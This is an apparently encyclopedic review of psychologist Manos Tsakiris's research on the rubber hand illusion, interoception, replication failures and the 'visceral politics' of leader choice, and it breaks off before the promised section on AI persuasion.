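# Manos Tsakiris: a career from body awareness to political emotion and AI persuasion

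## Training and the study of body ownership, 1995 to 2016

Manos Tsakiris (born in Athens in 1977) is a professor of psychology at Royal Holloway, University of London. He studies how people experience their own bodies, and how that experience relates to their sense of self, their perception of others and their political behaviour. Royal Holloway lists him as head of its Lab of Action & Body and, since 2021, as director of the Centre for the Politics of Feelings. He began by studying in the laboratory how a person comes to feel that a hand is their own, and later broadened his research. If bodily feeling helps to make the self, it may also affect how people see members of other groups and how they react to political images and words. He turned to politics with a project on images and the body that he began in 2016. According to *Prof. Dr. Manos Tsakiris*, a University of Vienna profile page,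 the project's start coincided with major political events in Europe and the United States. Some political material now comes from AI, which led him to co-author an experiment on persuasion by large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write in response to instructions.

Tsakiris's Academia Europaea member entry, *Manos Tsakiris*, lists a psychology degree from Panteion University in Athens (1995 to 1999), a master's in the philosophy of mental disorder from King's College London (2000), another in cognitive neuropsychology from University College London (2001), and a doctorate from UCL's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience (2006). He joined Royal Holloway in 2007 and became professor there in 2013. He won the Mind & Brain Young Investigator Prize in 2014 and the Experimental Psychology Society's early-career prize in 2015.

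Body ownership is the feeling that a body or body part is one's own. It is hard to study because psychologists like to compare a condition in which something is present with one in which it is absent, and this feeling never goes away. Two kinds of perception contribute to it. Exteroception is perception through sight, touch and the other outward senses, including perception of one's body from outside. Interoception is perception of the body's internal state, such as the heartbeat. Tsakiris's work up to 2010 was mostly about exteroception, and he added the heartbeat in a study published in 2011.

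### The rubber hand illusion

The rubber hand illusion, which other researchers introduced in 1998, offered a way around this difficulty. It is the feeling that a fake hand is one's own, produced by stroking it in time with one's hidden real hand. Using the same rubber hand, experimenters can produce or prevent the feeling by changing the pattern of stroking.

In *Neural Signatures of Body Ownership*, Tsakiris, Hesse and colleagues (2007) tested a version of the rubber hand illusion in a brain scanner. The volunteer lay with the right hand inside a frame, under a black screen. The experimenter first showed a ruler above the frame and asked where the middle finger was, and the volunteer read off a number. The ruler was then removed, and a life-size rubber hand came into view 15 centimetres from the real one. Two motor-driven paintbrushes, one for each hand, stroked the middle fingers for 125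 seconds. The brushes moved together in the synchronous condition, while in the asynchronous condition the brush on the real hand lagged by half a second to a second. Everything else stayed the same. After the rubber hand disappeared, the volunteer located the finger again, with the ruler shifted so that nobody could repeat the earlier number.

The change between the two answers is the proprioceptive drift, the distance in centimetres that the felt position of the hidden real hand moves toward the rubber hand. In a questionnaire about the feeling itself, volunteers rate statements, such as that the rubber hand seemed to be their own, from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement).

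In the scanner, drift correlated with activity in the right posterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and in the neighbouring frontal operculum. Of fifteen volunteers, the team excluded one for moving their head and four for not showing the expected pattern of drift. In the remaining ten, the effect of synchronous stroking on drift was 3 centimetres larger with a right rubber hand than with a left one. Because the team had selected these ten for showing a difference in that direction, the figure cannot be used to estimate the difference in people generally.

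That pattern came from earlier work with Patrick Haggard of UCL. In *The rubber hand illusion revisited*, Tsakiris and Haggard (2005) ran four experiments on what the illusion requires and concluded that matching sight and touch is necessary but not sufficient. Drift occurred only when the rubber hand lay in a posture similar to the real hand's, according to a summary by Wen, Muramatsu and colleagues (2016) in *Goal-Directed Movement Enhances Body Representation Updating*. The illusion also failed when the brush stroked the volunteer's left hand but the rubber hand was a right one, and when a wooden stick replaced the rubber hand.

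*Proprioceptive drift without illusions of ownership for rotated hands* (2011) partly qualifies the posture finding. It reports two experiments with a rubber hand turned by 180 degrees, in which participants showed drift but no feeling of ownership. Posture therefore does seem to matter for ownership, but drift is a poorer measure of ownership than was assumed in the 2005 experiments.

### A stored model of the body

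Tsakiris (2010), in *My body in the brain*, worked these results into a general account. An object has to pass three comparisons before it can feel like part of the body:

1. Its shape has to fit a stored description of what a body looks like and how its parts connect.
2. Its posture, and whether it is a left or a right hand, have to fit the present state of the real limb.
3. The touch the person sees has to match the touch the person feels, in timing and direction.

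When all three hold, the brain realigns its maps of seen and felt space, and the person feels the touch on the rubber hand and then feels that the hand is their own. The distinctive part of the proposal is the stored description, which lasts, whereas the record of posture changes with every movement. Tsakiris thought the description left out skin colour, so skin colour played no part in the comparison, a detail that became important a few years later.

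Tsakiris mainly disputed the view that any object can feel like part of the body if it is stroked in time with a person's hidden hand. Armel and Ramachandran had argued this in 2003 after an experiment in which they stroked a table in time with people's hidden hands, staged an "injury" to the table and measured the sweat response on the skin. Tsakiris went back to their numbers and found that the response averaged 0.34 for a rubber hand but only 0.24 for the table, the same as for a rubber hand in the control condition, where the stroking was out of time and should produce no illusion.

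Other evidence also supported the model. In *Hands only illusion*, Tsakiris, Carpenter and colleagues turned a plain wooden block into a wooden hand in three stages and compared it with a realistic rubber hand. They found ownership for body parts but not for other objects. In a 2008 experiment that the review describes, Tsakiris, Costantini and Haggard applied a single magnetic pulse over the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, 350 milliseconds after the touch. The pulse reduced drift toward the rubber hand and increased drift toward a neutral object. This would be expected if the region helps distinguish body parts from other objects. It is the model's most direct support, although the experiment again measured drift.

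Makin, Holmes and Ehrsson had proposed a simpler theory in 2008, in which the brain's ordinary mechanisms for combining sight and touch near the hand are enough to produce the illusion, provided the rubber hand lies in a plausible position. Tsakiris agreed that these mechanisms are necessary, but objected that they also operate when people use tools, which they do not feel to be parts of themselves, and that they respond to objects near a rubber hand even when the posture is wrong and the illusion fails. This is a good argument, but his appeal to brain damage is weaker. He held that injury to the premotor areas involved does not make patients disown a limb, but for one key patient this depends on her not having mentioned disownership, "at least not as the case is reported".

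### The objection from suggestion

Both camps assumed that the illusion is perceptual. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) questioned that in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*. Some people can respond to suggestion, even without a hypnotist, by producing vivid experiences that feel involuntary. Lush and colleagues call this stable trait phenomenological control. A volunteer who watches two brushes moving together can work out what they are expected to feel, and may then produce that experience.

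They tested 353 people and scored each from 0 to 5 for hypnotisability. Each additional point was associated with a 0.57-point rise in illusion ratings on the seven-point scale. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in those ratings and about 2% of the variation in drift. It also predicted ratings after asynchronous stroking, which researchers had treated as a control for suggestion.

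In the stronger test, Lush and colleagues told one group to expect the illusion from synchronous stroking and another to expect it from asynchronous stroking. The instructions did not change what people expected, so the experiment could not establish cause. The preregistered analysis, recorded before the data were collected, tested whether more hypnotisable people show a larger difference between the two kinds of stroking. For ratings, the slope was almost exactly zero, but there were too few participants to settle the question.

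Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues, including Tsakiris, replied in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022). They reanalysed the data from all 353 people and again found no link between hypnotisability and the difference between conditions. For the ratings, their analysis favoured "no link" by more than five to one. Even the least suggestible quarter reported the illusion. They also argued that suggestion does not explain the results of experiments with finer delays, in which the illusion weakens gradually and vanishes once seen and felt touch are more than 200 to 300 milliseconds apart.

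Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, answered that subtracting asynchronous from synchronous scores does not remove the effect of expectation, because people expect more from synchronous stroking. The original data support this. Among participants given no special instructions, the average expectation was 0.7 for synchronous stroking and −0.6 for asynchronous. Suggestible people could meet the expectation by having the experience, and others by giving the answer they thought was wanted. Lush and Seth added that agreement with the plain ownership statement averaged only 0.7 out of 3, and that their model predicted a score of 1 or more only for the most hypnotisable 31%.

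In a second reanalysis, *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Slater and Ehrsson (2022) tested the rival explanations in one statistical model. They found that synchrony mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, while hypnotisability contributed modestly and stated expectations almost nothing. Synchronous stroking produced a stronger illusion than asynchronous stroking at every level of hypnotisability.

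This is the best evidence on Tsakiris's side, but the data are poorly suited to the purpose. Slater and Ehrsson report that every participant had first heard a recording that explained how the illusion works. The misleading instructions left the illusion unchanged, as Ehrsson and colleagues stressed, but they also left expectations unchanged, so this result doesn't help much. Suggestibility probably raises people's ratings somewhat, and timing matters a good deal more. We can't tell from these data how much of the timing effect is itself due to expectation. The drift was also small. In the group without instructions, it was 0.93 centimetres after synchronous stroking and 0.38 after asynchronous stroking.

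### PLASTICSELF and other people's skin

Well before this dispute, Tsakiris had begun using the illusion to study other questions. His first European Research Council grant, PLASTICSELF, ran from 2011 to 2016 and was worth €1,444,463, according to the University of Vienna. Its two questions, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, were what happens to a person's sense of identity when their face changes, as in a face transplant, and whether a change in how people represent their own body alters how they perceive others.

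The best-known study of how body ownership affects attitudes to others is *Experiencing ownership over a dark-skinned body reduces implicit racial bias* (2013), by Maister, Sebanz and colleagues, with Tsakiris as last author. The researchers gave light-skinned Caucasian participants the illusion that a dark-skinned rubber hand was theirs. They measured attitudes before and after with the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort faces together with good or bad words. The faces were drawings, identical except for skin colour. Participants who felt more ownership of the dark hand showed a larger drop in bias, and ownership of a light hand had no such effect. The researchers stressed that the drop depended on the felt change in ownership, not on the stroking used to induce it.

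That last point is the weak one, because an experimenter can assign people to a type of stroking but can't control how strongly they feel the illusion. Those who felt it most strongly may have differed from the others in some other way. Suggestibility is an obvious candidate, given what Lush and colleagues later found.

*Change my body, change my mind* (Farmer, Maister and Tsakiris, 2014) was a larger and in some respects stricter follow-up. It assigned 148 white participants to a black or a white rubber hand and to synchronous or asynchronous stroking. This time the test used grey-scale photographs of black faces, so that facial features rather than skin tone marked the group. Attitudes were more favourable after synchronous than after asynchronous stroking of the black hand. With the white hand, the type of stroking made no significant difference.

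The group averages qualify this. With the black hand, the mean score rose from 0.01 to 0.05 after synchronous stroking and fell from 0.01 to −0.11 after asynchronous stroking, where higher is more favourable. Most of the gap therefore comes from attitudes worsening after asynchronous stroking. Farmer and colleagues suggest that mismatched stroking may emphasise how unlike oneself the other hand is. The effect also held only for participants who started with less favourable attitudes, and the strength of felt ownership did not predict the change. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS nevertheless describes attitudes improving in step with the intensity of the illusion and adds that later studies replicated "the same findings". The 2014 experiment did find an effect of stroking a black hand, but it did not reproduce the link with intensity that was central to Maister and colleagues'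 account.

Other groups moved the idea into virtual reality, where a participant can look down and see a whole body of another colour moving as they move. The results conflict:

- *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, from 2016, reports a sustained reduction in implicit bias.
- *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias*, from 2017, reports strong ownership of the virtual body whatever its colour, and no change on the implicit test.
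- *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment*, from 2023, reports a reduction again. It also discusses two earlier studies in which bias went up, both of which had placed participants in negative or stressful scenes.

Skin colour may also affect ownership, contrary to the 2010 model. In *The influence of skin colour on the experience of ownership*, a rubber-hand study from 2017, white participants took longer to feel that a black hand was theirs, and the illusion was weaker. Participants who showed more bias on the implicit test took longer still. Farmer and colleagues had found neither pattern. It is reasonable to conclude from these studies that implicit attitudes can shift briefly under some conditions, but not that prejudice can be dependably reduced this way.

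### A transplanted face

The question about faces took much longer to answer because researchers needed a patient they could test both before and after the operation. Azevedo, Diaz-Siso and colleagues (2023) studied such a patient in *Re-cognizing the new self*. Tsakiris helped to design the study, analyse the data and write the paper. The abstract repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the PLASTICSELF proposal about new faces and new identities.

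The study had only one participant, a 25-year-old man who had suffered a gunshot injury to the face in June 2016 and received a partial face transplant in January 2018. By April 2020, surgeons had performed only 47 face transplants worldwide, on 46 people. According to Royal Holloway's *Facial transplant recipient recognises new appearance as their own*, the researchers tested him five times over 28 months, at eight and two months before the operation and three times after it.

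In each session he saw pictures that blended his own face with a familiar person's in varying proportions, and pressed a key to say whether each looked more like himself or the other person. The team used his answers to calculate the percentage of his own face at which he was equally likely to choose either. A low percentage meant he readily took a blended face for his own.

| His face | 8 months before | 2 months before | 1st session after | 2nd session after | 3rd session after |
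|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 43.7 | 46.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| Injured | 57.4 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 50.6 |
| Transplanted | – | – | 57.6 | 62.7 | 49.5 |

Before the operation, he still identified most readily with his original face, after well over a year with the injured one. Poor face recognition does not explain this, since he recognised the other people almost perfectly throughout. After the operation, the gap between the figures for the transplanted face and the original narrowed from 15.7 points to 11.1 and then 8.1. Azevedo and colleagues interpret this as him gradually adopting the new face. But in the last session the figure for the injured face also dropped steeply, to within about a point of the figure for the new one, so by then his key presses hardly distinguished the two. Azevedo and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because there were so few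 observations.

The argument therefore depends largely on the brain scans. Before the transplant, midline brain regions that other researchers associate with thinking about oneself, including the medial frontal cortex, responded more strongly to the patient's pre-injury face than to his injured one. The Guernsey Press (2023) reported that within 20 months of the operation, the medial frontal cortex was responding to the transplanted face much as it did to his pre-injury face.

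## Interoception and the stability of the self, 2011 to 2024

The rubber hand illusion is strong in some people and barely noticeable in others, even though everyone in an experiment sees the same rubber hand in the same posture with the same brush strokes. Tsakiris's 2010 model did not explain this variation. In *Just a heartbeat away from one's body*, Tsakiris, Tajadura-Jiménez and Costantini (2011) looked for an explanation in interoception, asking whether people who perceive their own heartbeat well are less susceptible to the illusion.

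### The 2011 experiment

The volunteers were 46 women with an average age of 21.5. They began with the heartbeat counting task, in which each woman silently counted her heartbeats without taking her pulse while a sensor recorded the true number. She did this over four intervals of 100, 45, 35 and 25 seconds, in random order, and nobody told her how long an interval had lasted or how well she had done. The task gives a score for interoceptive accuracy, which the paper calls interoceptive sensitivity.

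The researchers split the group at the median score of 0.64. That gave 23 women with high accuracy, who averaged 0.81, and 23 with low accuracy, who averaged 0.49. All of them then had two minutes of synchronous and two minutes of asynchronous stroking. The accepted manuscript has these group averages:

| Measure | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drift after synchronous stroking (cm) | 0.11 | 1.98 |
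| Drift after asynchronous stroking (cm) | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Ownership rating after synchronous stroking (−3 to +3) | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| Ownership rating after asynchronous stroking (−3 to +3) | −1.59 | −1.77 |

Only the drift after synchronous stroking differed significantly between the groups. Before stroking, the two groups were about equally good at locating the hidden finger, and they were similar in skin temperature, body mass index and dissatisfaction with their bodies. Tsakiris and his co-authors concluded that accuracy has its effect while the brain combines sight and touch.

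Across all 46 women, accuracy accounted for about 12% of the variation in the drift measure (synchronous drift minus asynchronous drift), which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.35. In a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.07 and −0.58, so the experiment left the size of the effect very uncertain.

The other measures gave weaker support. The real hand cooled slightly more in the low-accuracy group, a change that some researchers take as a sign of the illusion. But accuracy explained only 4% of the variation in cooling, and 6% of the variation in agreement with the statement that the rubber hand seemed to be one's own. With 46 people, neither percentage is large enough to be significant at the level the paper claims, unless it had already been adjusted for sample size. The groups did not differ on the questionnaire as a whole. The high-accuracy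 women showed no sign of the illusion in their drift, but they reported feeling it, and their ownership ratings rose by more than two points when the stroking was synchronous.

### What a heartbeat count measures

For each interval, the score is one minus the error as a share of the true count, and the final score is the mean over the four intervals:

accuracy = ¼ Σ (1 − |recorded − counted| / recorded)

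The table compares the scores a woman with a steady pulse of 72 beats a minute would get if she felt most of her heartbeats and if she felt none and counted seconds instead.

| Interval | Recorded beats | Beats she feels | Score | Seconds she counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 45 s | 54 | 45 | 0.83 | 45 | 0.83 |
| 35 s | 42 | 35 | 0.83 | 35 | 0.83 |
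| 25 s | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | | 0.80 | | 0.83 |

In the heartbeat counting task, a participant whose pulse is about 72 beats per minute would score higher by counting seconds than by reporting only the heartbeats she feels. That score would have put her comfortably in the high-accuracy group in the 2011 study. If she knows her pulse rate and counts at that pace, she scores a perfect 1 without feeling any heartbeats.

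Tsakiris and his co-authors defended the task by arguing that people get similar scores when they repeat it, and that the scores agree well with other tests of heartbeat detection. The similar scores are weak support, because someone who guesses at a steady pace today will probably do the same next month. The agreement with other tests is better support, provided those tests are sound. Yamagata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the relationship between illusory hand ownership induced by visuotactile synchrony* that other researchers have since questioned the task's validity, and that knowing one's heart rate seems to raise the score.

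### Internal signals as an anchor

Tsakiris and his colleagues favored the explanation that the brain weighs internal and external signals together when it works out what belongs to the body. In people with low interoceptive accuracy, the external signals dominate, so a convincing rubber hand more easily feels like their own. The researchers attributed this weighing to the right insula, which others had linked to heartbeat perception and whose activity had correlated with drift in Tsakiris's 2007 scanner study. The overlap is suggestive, but the 2011 experiment involved no scanning. They also considered that people who notice little inside their bodies might have more attention left for the brush strokes, but thought this unlikely because earlier research had found that, if anything, people with high accuracy do better on attention tasks.

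Tsakiris built a general theory on this. The body has to keep its internal state within narrow limits to survive, while what a person sees and touches changes constantly. In the theory, internal signals therefore keep the self stable, and the outward senses allow it to change. CORDIS compares the stabilizing role to interoception's part in physiological homeostasis, the body's regulation of things like temperature and blood pressure.

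The experiment tested how accurately people could count their heartbeats, which is at best an indirect measure of what this theory describes. The brain regulates the heart whether or not a person can count the beats, so someone who can't count them doesn't necessarily have weak internal signals.

Some experiments avoid the problem by making the internal signal visible. Yamagata and colleagues describe one in which participants saw a virtual hand flash either in or out of time with their own heartbeat. When the flashes were in time, participants had the illusion that the hand was theirs. Tsakiris's review, *The multisensory basis of the self*, covers similar work with breathing. People who saw an image of their own torso flash in time with their breaths felt that they were located nearer to the image, but did not feel that it was their body.

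These results show that internal signals affect how people experience their bodies, but they complicate the idea that these signals anchor the sense of self, because here the heartbeat helps people experience a new body part as their own. Yamagata and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of perception may be flexible and complementary. Tsakiris could reply that the heartbeat still marks what belongs to the self, and that the experimenters have merely attached that mark to something else. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since internal signals could then either strengthen or weaken an illusion.

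### Attempts to repeat the result

Critchley, Botan and Ward (2021), in *Absence of reliable physiological signature of illusory body ownership*, tested 37 people at the University of Sussex and had heartbeat data for 34. Hugo Critchley was unlikely to be biased against the 2011 paper, which had relied on his research for its argument about the insula. The illusion worked, with an average drift of 2.6 centimetres after synchronous stroking and 0.5 after asynchronous. But the correlation between accuracy and the difference in drift was only −0.11, which is about 1% of the variation, and the data favoured no correlation by about six to one. Ownership ratings did not differ significantly between high and low scorers either, though the evidence for no difference was weaker, at 2.3 to one.

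The team used a slightly different formula, dividing each error by the average of the recorded and reported counts. This is unlikely to matter much, since the woman in the example who feels most of her heartbeats would score 0.78 instead of 0.80.

Yamagata and colleagues looked only at the feeling of ownership. They analysed data from 50 new participants in Japan and 58 from a 2020 study by Horváth and colleagues, and estimated how much accuracy changes the effect of synchronous stroking on agreement with the statement "It seemed like the rubber hand was my hand." If the 2011 finding holds, this coefficient should be negative. It was 0.33 in the new data (95% range −2.25 to 2.98) and 0.28 in the older data (−1.29 to 1.85). Accuracy explained an estimated 1% to 2% of the differences in susceptibility.

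Those ranges are very wide, and Yamagata and colleagues say that larger samples are needed. Their new experiment was also limited because only 12 of the 50 participants clearly experienced the illusion, perhaps because the fake hand had soft, boneless fingers and wore a thick knitted glove. The older data also showed no link, and they are more informative because 31 of those 58 people clearly experienced the illusion. The team also searched the literature in August 2022 and found 93 articles that cited the 2011 paper and mentioned the rubber hand illusion. None reported a rigorous replication of the ownership result.

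Kaneno, Pasqualotto and Ashida (2024) ran the smallest of the three studies, *Influence of interoception and body movement on the rubber hand illusion*. They gave the ordinary illusion to 20 students in Kyoto and split them at the median score, as the 2011 study had done. High and low scorers did not differ in ownership or drift. A separate group of 20 experienced a version in which the rubber finger moved with their own. In this group, people who reported on a questionnaire that they often notice bodily sensations felt more ownership of the hand, the opposite of what would be expected if interoception anchored the sense of self. With so few participants, this result is weak evidence.

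No single one of these failures is decisive. The two groups of 2011 differed by about 0.7 standard deviations in the drift measure. If the real difference were that large, an experiment with 17 people in each group, like Critchley's, would detect it about half the time, and one with ten in each group about three times in ten. Critchley's data are also still compatible with a correlation of −0.35. But Kaneno and colleagues list five studies that found no link, including those by Critchley and Yamagata, and one from 2013, with virtual hands and a different heartbeat test, in which people with higher accuracy showed more drift. A real effect of the original size should have appeared again in at least one of these studies. The true effect most likely explains much less than 12% of the variation, and it may be zero.

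Yamagata and colleagues suggest that a third factor affecting both scores may have produced the original correlation. They consider expectation, which was also suspected in the dispute over hypnotisability, but doubt that it explains the result, because what people know about their heart rate tends to raise accuracy scores. Chance is a simpler explanation than a third factor.

Tsakiris has continued to support the theory. *Interoceptive Awareness Is Negatively Related to the Exteroceptive Manipulation of Bodily Self-Location* (Bekrater-Bodmann, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020), which he co-authored, reported a similar pattern with a different illusion, one that makes people feel displaced from their own bodies. The project summary in CORDIS's *Inside the Self*, which covers the period to August 2024, still states that interoception limits how far outside signals can change the sense of one's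 body, and does not mention the failed replications. Other researchers also repeat the idea, as in *What size and shape am I?*, a paper on how people judge their own body size.

The specific claim that people who are good at counting heartbeats resist the rubber hand illusion has not held up. The broader claim that signals from inside the body contribute to the sense of having a body still stands, though the flashing-hand experiments are better evidence for it than the 2011 study.

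### INtheSELF

Most of these failures appeared while Tsakiris was running a large project on the theory. INtheSELF was his second European Research Council grant, after PLASTICSELF, and was worth €1,998,393 according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Inside the Self*, a reprint of European Commission data. Royal Holloway dates it from September 2017 to August 2022, but the Commission's reports run to August 2024, which suggests an extension. It had four work packages:

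1. New methods for measuring and changing interoception. The team reports that mild stimulation of a branch of the vagus nerve in the ear improved people's accuracy. It also developed a heartbeat task that people can do online.
2. The balance between stability and change in the self. This covered recognition of one's own face, the feeling of control over one's actions, and the perception of time.
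3. Development in infancy and adolescence.
4. Relations with other people, including empathy and judgements of trustworthiness.

The ear stimulation could allow a much better test of the theory than the 2011 design, because researchers who can raise a person's accuracy can check whether the illusion then weakens in that person. CORDIS reports the gain in accuracy but no such test.

Infants can't count their heartbeats, so Maister, Tang and Tsakiris (2017), in *Neurobehavioral evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in early infancy*, devised a task for five-month-olds. As *Measuring Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy in Infancy* explains, the infant watches a character that pulses either in time with the infant's own heart or about 10% faster or slower, with a sound on each pulse. The character stays on screen until the infant looks away, for up to 20 seconds. An infant who looks longer at one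 kind of pulsing than the other must be able to tell them apart, which requires some perception of the heartbeat.

The 29 infants in that study looked longer at the out-of-time character. *Infants' interoception is associated with eye contact in dyadic social interactions* found the same preference and attributed it to infants' liking for novelty. But in *Respiratory and cardiac interoceptive sensitivity in the first two years of life*, a 2025 study that Tsakiris co-authored, infants aged 3, 9 and 18 months showed the opposite preference. Preferences can change with age or procedure, so this doesn't refute the method, but it does make a given infant's looking time harder to interpret.

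In the project's main infant finding, reported by CORDIS, infants with greater interoceptive sensitivity at 13 months were slower to recognise themselves in a mirror at 21 months. In the mirror self-recognition test, an experimenter secretly marks a child's face and watches whether the child reaches for the mark on seeing the reflection. *How does the developing mind construct a self?* reports that about half of children in Western cultures pass by 18 months and nearly all by 24 months. The finding fits the theory that a strong sense of the body from inside should make a child slower to identify with an image outside it. It probably comes from Donaghy's doctoral thesis, *Developing a self from the inside out* (2024), which Tsakiris co-supervised and which followed infants at the same two ages.

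CORDIS goes further and says that the sensitivity "led to" the delay. Following the same children over time shows which came first, but some other difference between the children could have caused both. CORDIS also gives no sample size or effect size. Given what happened to the adult finding, this one needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

In a separate comparison of girls before and after puberty, lower interoceptive awareness was associated with a greater chance of body dissatisfaction in late puberty but not in early puberty. CORDIS elsewhere describes this as an inverse correlation between interoception and body-image satisfaction, which would mean the opposite and is presumably an error.

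The team also adapted the infant task for macaque monkeys. CORDIS reports that the monkeys showed a pattern similar to the infants', and calls this the first evidence of interoceptive sensitivity in the species. If macaques do sense their own heartbeats, the ability does not depend on language or on any human idea of a self. The finding has no direct bearing on whether the heartbeat stabilises the self, but it would let researchers study the biology of interoception in animals.

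### Heartbeats and racial stereotypes

Tsakiris had already begun to connect the heart with social judgement in *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* (2017), written with Ruben Azevedo, Sarah Garfinkel and Hugo Critchley. Pressure sensors in the arteries send a burst of signals to the brain each time the heart contracts, and are quieter between beats. The researchers timed pictures to appear either during the burst or between beats, and asked participants to tell weapons from harmless objects shown with Black or white faces or figures. The experiments did not depend on participants' ability to count their heartbeats.

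Participants were more likely to mistake a harmless object for a weapon when it appeared with a Black person, and this bias was stronger during the burst. The experimenters controlled the timing and showed the same people pictures at both moments, so the result can't be due to differences between individuals, as the 2011 result might be. Another experiment tested a positive stereotype, that Black people are athletic, and found no effect of timing. The heartbeat therefore seems to have amplified a perception of threat rather than stereotypes in general.

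## From bodily feeling to politics, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the NOMIS Foundation, a Swiss research funder, gave Tsakiris its first award for distinguished scientists. The award paid for Body and Image in Arts and Sciences (BIAS), a project at the Warburg Institute, the University of London's centre for the history of images and culture. In *The highways of culture the pathways of the mind*, Tsakiris (2017) wrote that the project launched in September 2016 and described the laboratory's first study as extending his work on heartbeats and racial stereotypes.

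### Pictures and belief

The project examined how people relate to one another in a culture full of images. Tsakiris was interested in why pictures move people, and he thought that the brain's visual system, though thoroughly studied, might not explain it. He drew on the art historian David Freedberg, then the Warburg's outgoing director, who had observed that people tend to respond to an image of a king as if the king were present. This raises the question of whether a person's bodily reaction to a picture affects whether they believe it.

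Tsakiris and his collaborators, who included specialists in photojournalism, computer science and political science, studied this question using distressing news photographs. He chose them for a political reason. In a talk summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Building bridges*, he argued that a viewer's first judgements about an image, including whether it is real, can influence political debates. His example was European news coverage of refugees, which may dehumanise them when it shows them in large anonymous groups.

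In *A body of evidence*, a 2020 preprint, Azevedo, Tucciarelli and colleagues including Tsakiris found that people's reactions to photographs predicted whether they judged the pictures to be real. They suggested that people use a strong reaction as a cue that a picture is genuine. *Real is the new sexy* (2024), a study of sexual arousal, later cited the preprint.

People might instead react weakly to a photograph because they have already decided that it is staged. When other researchers told people that unpleasant pictures were fictional, those who believed it rated the pictures as less intense and reacted less physically. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the bodily state and see whether the judgement changes too. The heartbeat-timing method comes closer to doing this, and Tsakiris next used it to study political choice.

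### Visceral politics

By 2020 he was making a much broader claim. Tsakiris, in *Politics is visceral*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, argued that human beings are embodied and emotional creatures first and rational ones second. He used the term visceral politics for the two-way influence between bodily states and political behaviour. Tsakiris, Vehar and Tucciarelli (2021), in *Visceral politics*, gave the idea its academic form. Their argument has three steps:

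1. **Bodily states give rise to feelings.** The brain constantly predicts what the body will need, and it constructs emotions from bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts such as "anger". The same arousal can therefore become fear in one person and anger in another.
2. **Feelings affect political choices.** After the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, people who mainly felt fear were less likely to support the far-right Front National than people who mainly felt anger.
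3. **Political conditions alter bodily states.** Lasting uncertainty about money, health care or the future keeps the body under stress. Physiologists call the accumulated wear allostatic load, and it makes feelings harder to regulate.

In the third step, which leads back to the first, Tsakiris and colleagues predict that people under chronic stress will find it harder to identify what they feel and will more readily accept a label from someone else, especially someone powerful. They quote Donald Trump telling a rally that his supporters were a majority and were angry. If they are right, such a speech can help turn arousal into anger when it might have become something else. This is the most original part of the theory, but they present it as a question for future research and have not tested it experimentally.

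Their evidence for the third step is mostly correlational. They cite a study of 170 countries in which experience of democracy explained differences in deaths from heart disease and several other causes better than national income did. They also cite The Economist's calculation that modestly better health in three states, including 7% less diabetes in Michigan, would have changed the result of the 2016 US presidential election. Health and politics are evidently related, but poor health also goes with poverty and age, which affect voting in other ways. Neither analysis measured bodily changes in response to politics.

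The essay also had a moral conclusion, which Paul quotes in *Politics plays out in the body*: "Our politics should make our bodies feel safe". Tsakiris added that politics should help people tolerate uncertainty. Physiological evidence can't show that politics should pursue either aim, and the first isn't enough without the second, since a government could also make people feel safe by misleading them.

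### Choosing a leader

In a small experiment in the 2021 paper, 39 volunteers looked at pairs of computer-generated faces and chose which person they would vote for in a national election. The faces varied in how dominant and how trustworthy they looked, and the researchers treated a dominant, untrustworthy face as that of an authoritarian leader.

Each pair flashed on the screen for about eight seconds in time with the volunteer's heart. In some of the 90 trials, the flashes came 200 milliseconds after the electrical peak of each heartbeat, when sensors in the arteries send a burst of signals. In the other trials, they came 500 milliseconds after the peak, between bursts. The researchers expected the signals to act like anxiety or fear rather than anger, and so to make authoritarian-looking leaders less attractive.

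The estimated probability of choosing such a leader was 0.391 when the faces coincided with the signals and 0.411 when they did not. The difference of two percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.01, confidence interval 0.5 to 3.5 points).

Tsakiris and colleagues reject the explanation that volunteers saw the faces less clearly while the sensors were active, because volunteers were about as confident in their choices in both conditions. A better reason to reject it is that poorer vision should make choices more random and bring the probability closer to 0.5, but the probability moved further away.

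The experiment connects a bodily signal to a choice but does not show that a feeling came in between, because the researchers did not ask the volunteers what they felt during the trials. Tsakiris and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might work through perception or memory instead of emotion. The volunteers were mostly liberal, and the faces had no parties or policies attached to them. The experiment did not test whether political conditions alter the body.

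The NOMIS Foundation's *Body and Image in Arts and Sciences (BIAS)* summarises a related set of three studies with 94 students that gives the result some support. Faces looked less trustworthy when they flashed during the signals, but not when they flashed between them, which suggests that the active phase produces the effect. This may be compatible with the election task, where the same signals made people choose more trustworthy-looking leaders. Both faces flashed at the same moment in that task, so the signals could have made volunteers warier of the more threatening one.

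In a later study, Tsakiris and Mariana Von Mohr found that anger and fear change the facial traits that voters prefer in a leader, according to the NOMIS Foundation's profile of Tsakiris.

### A prediction that failed

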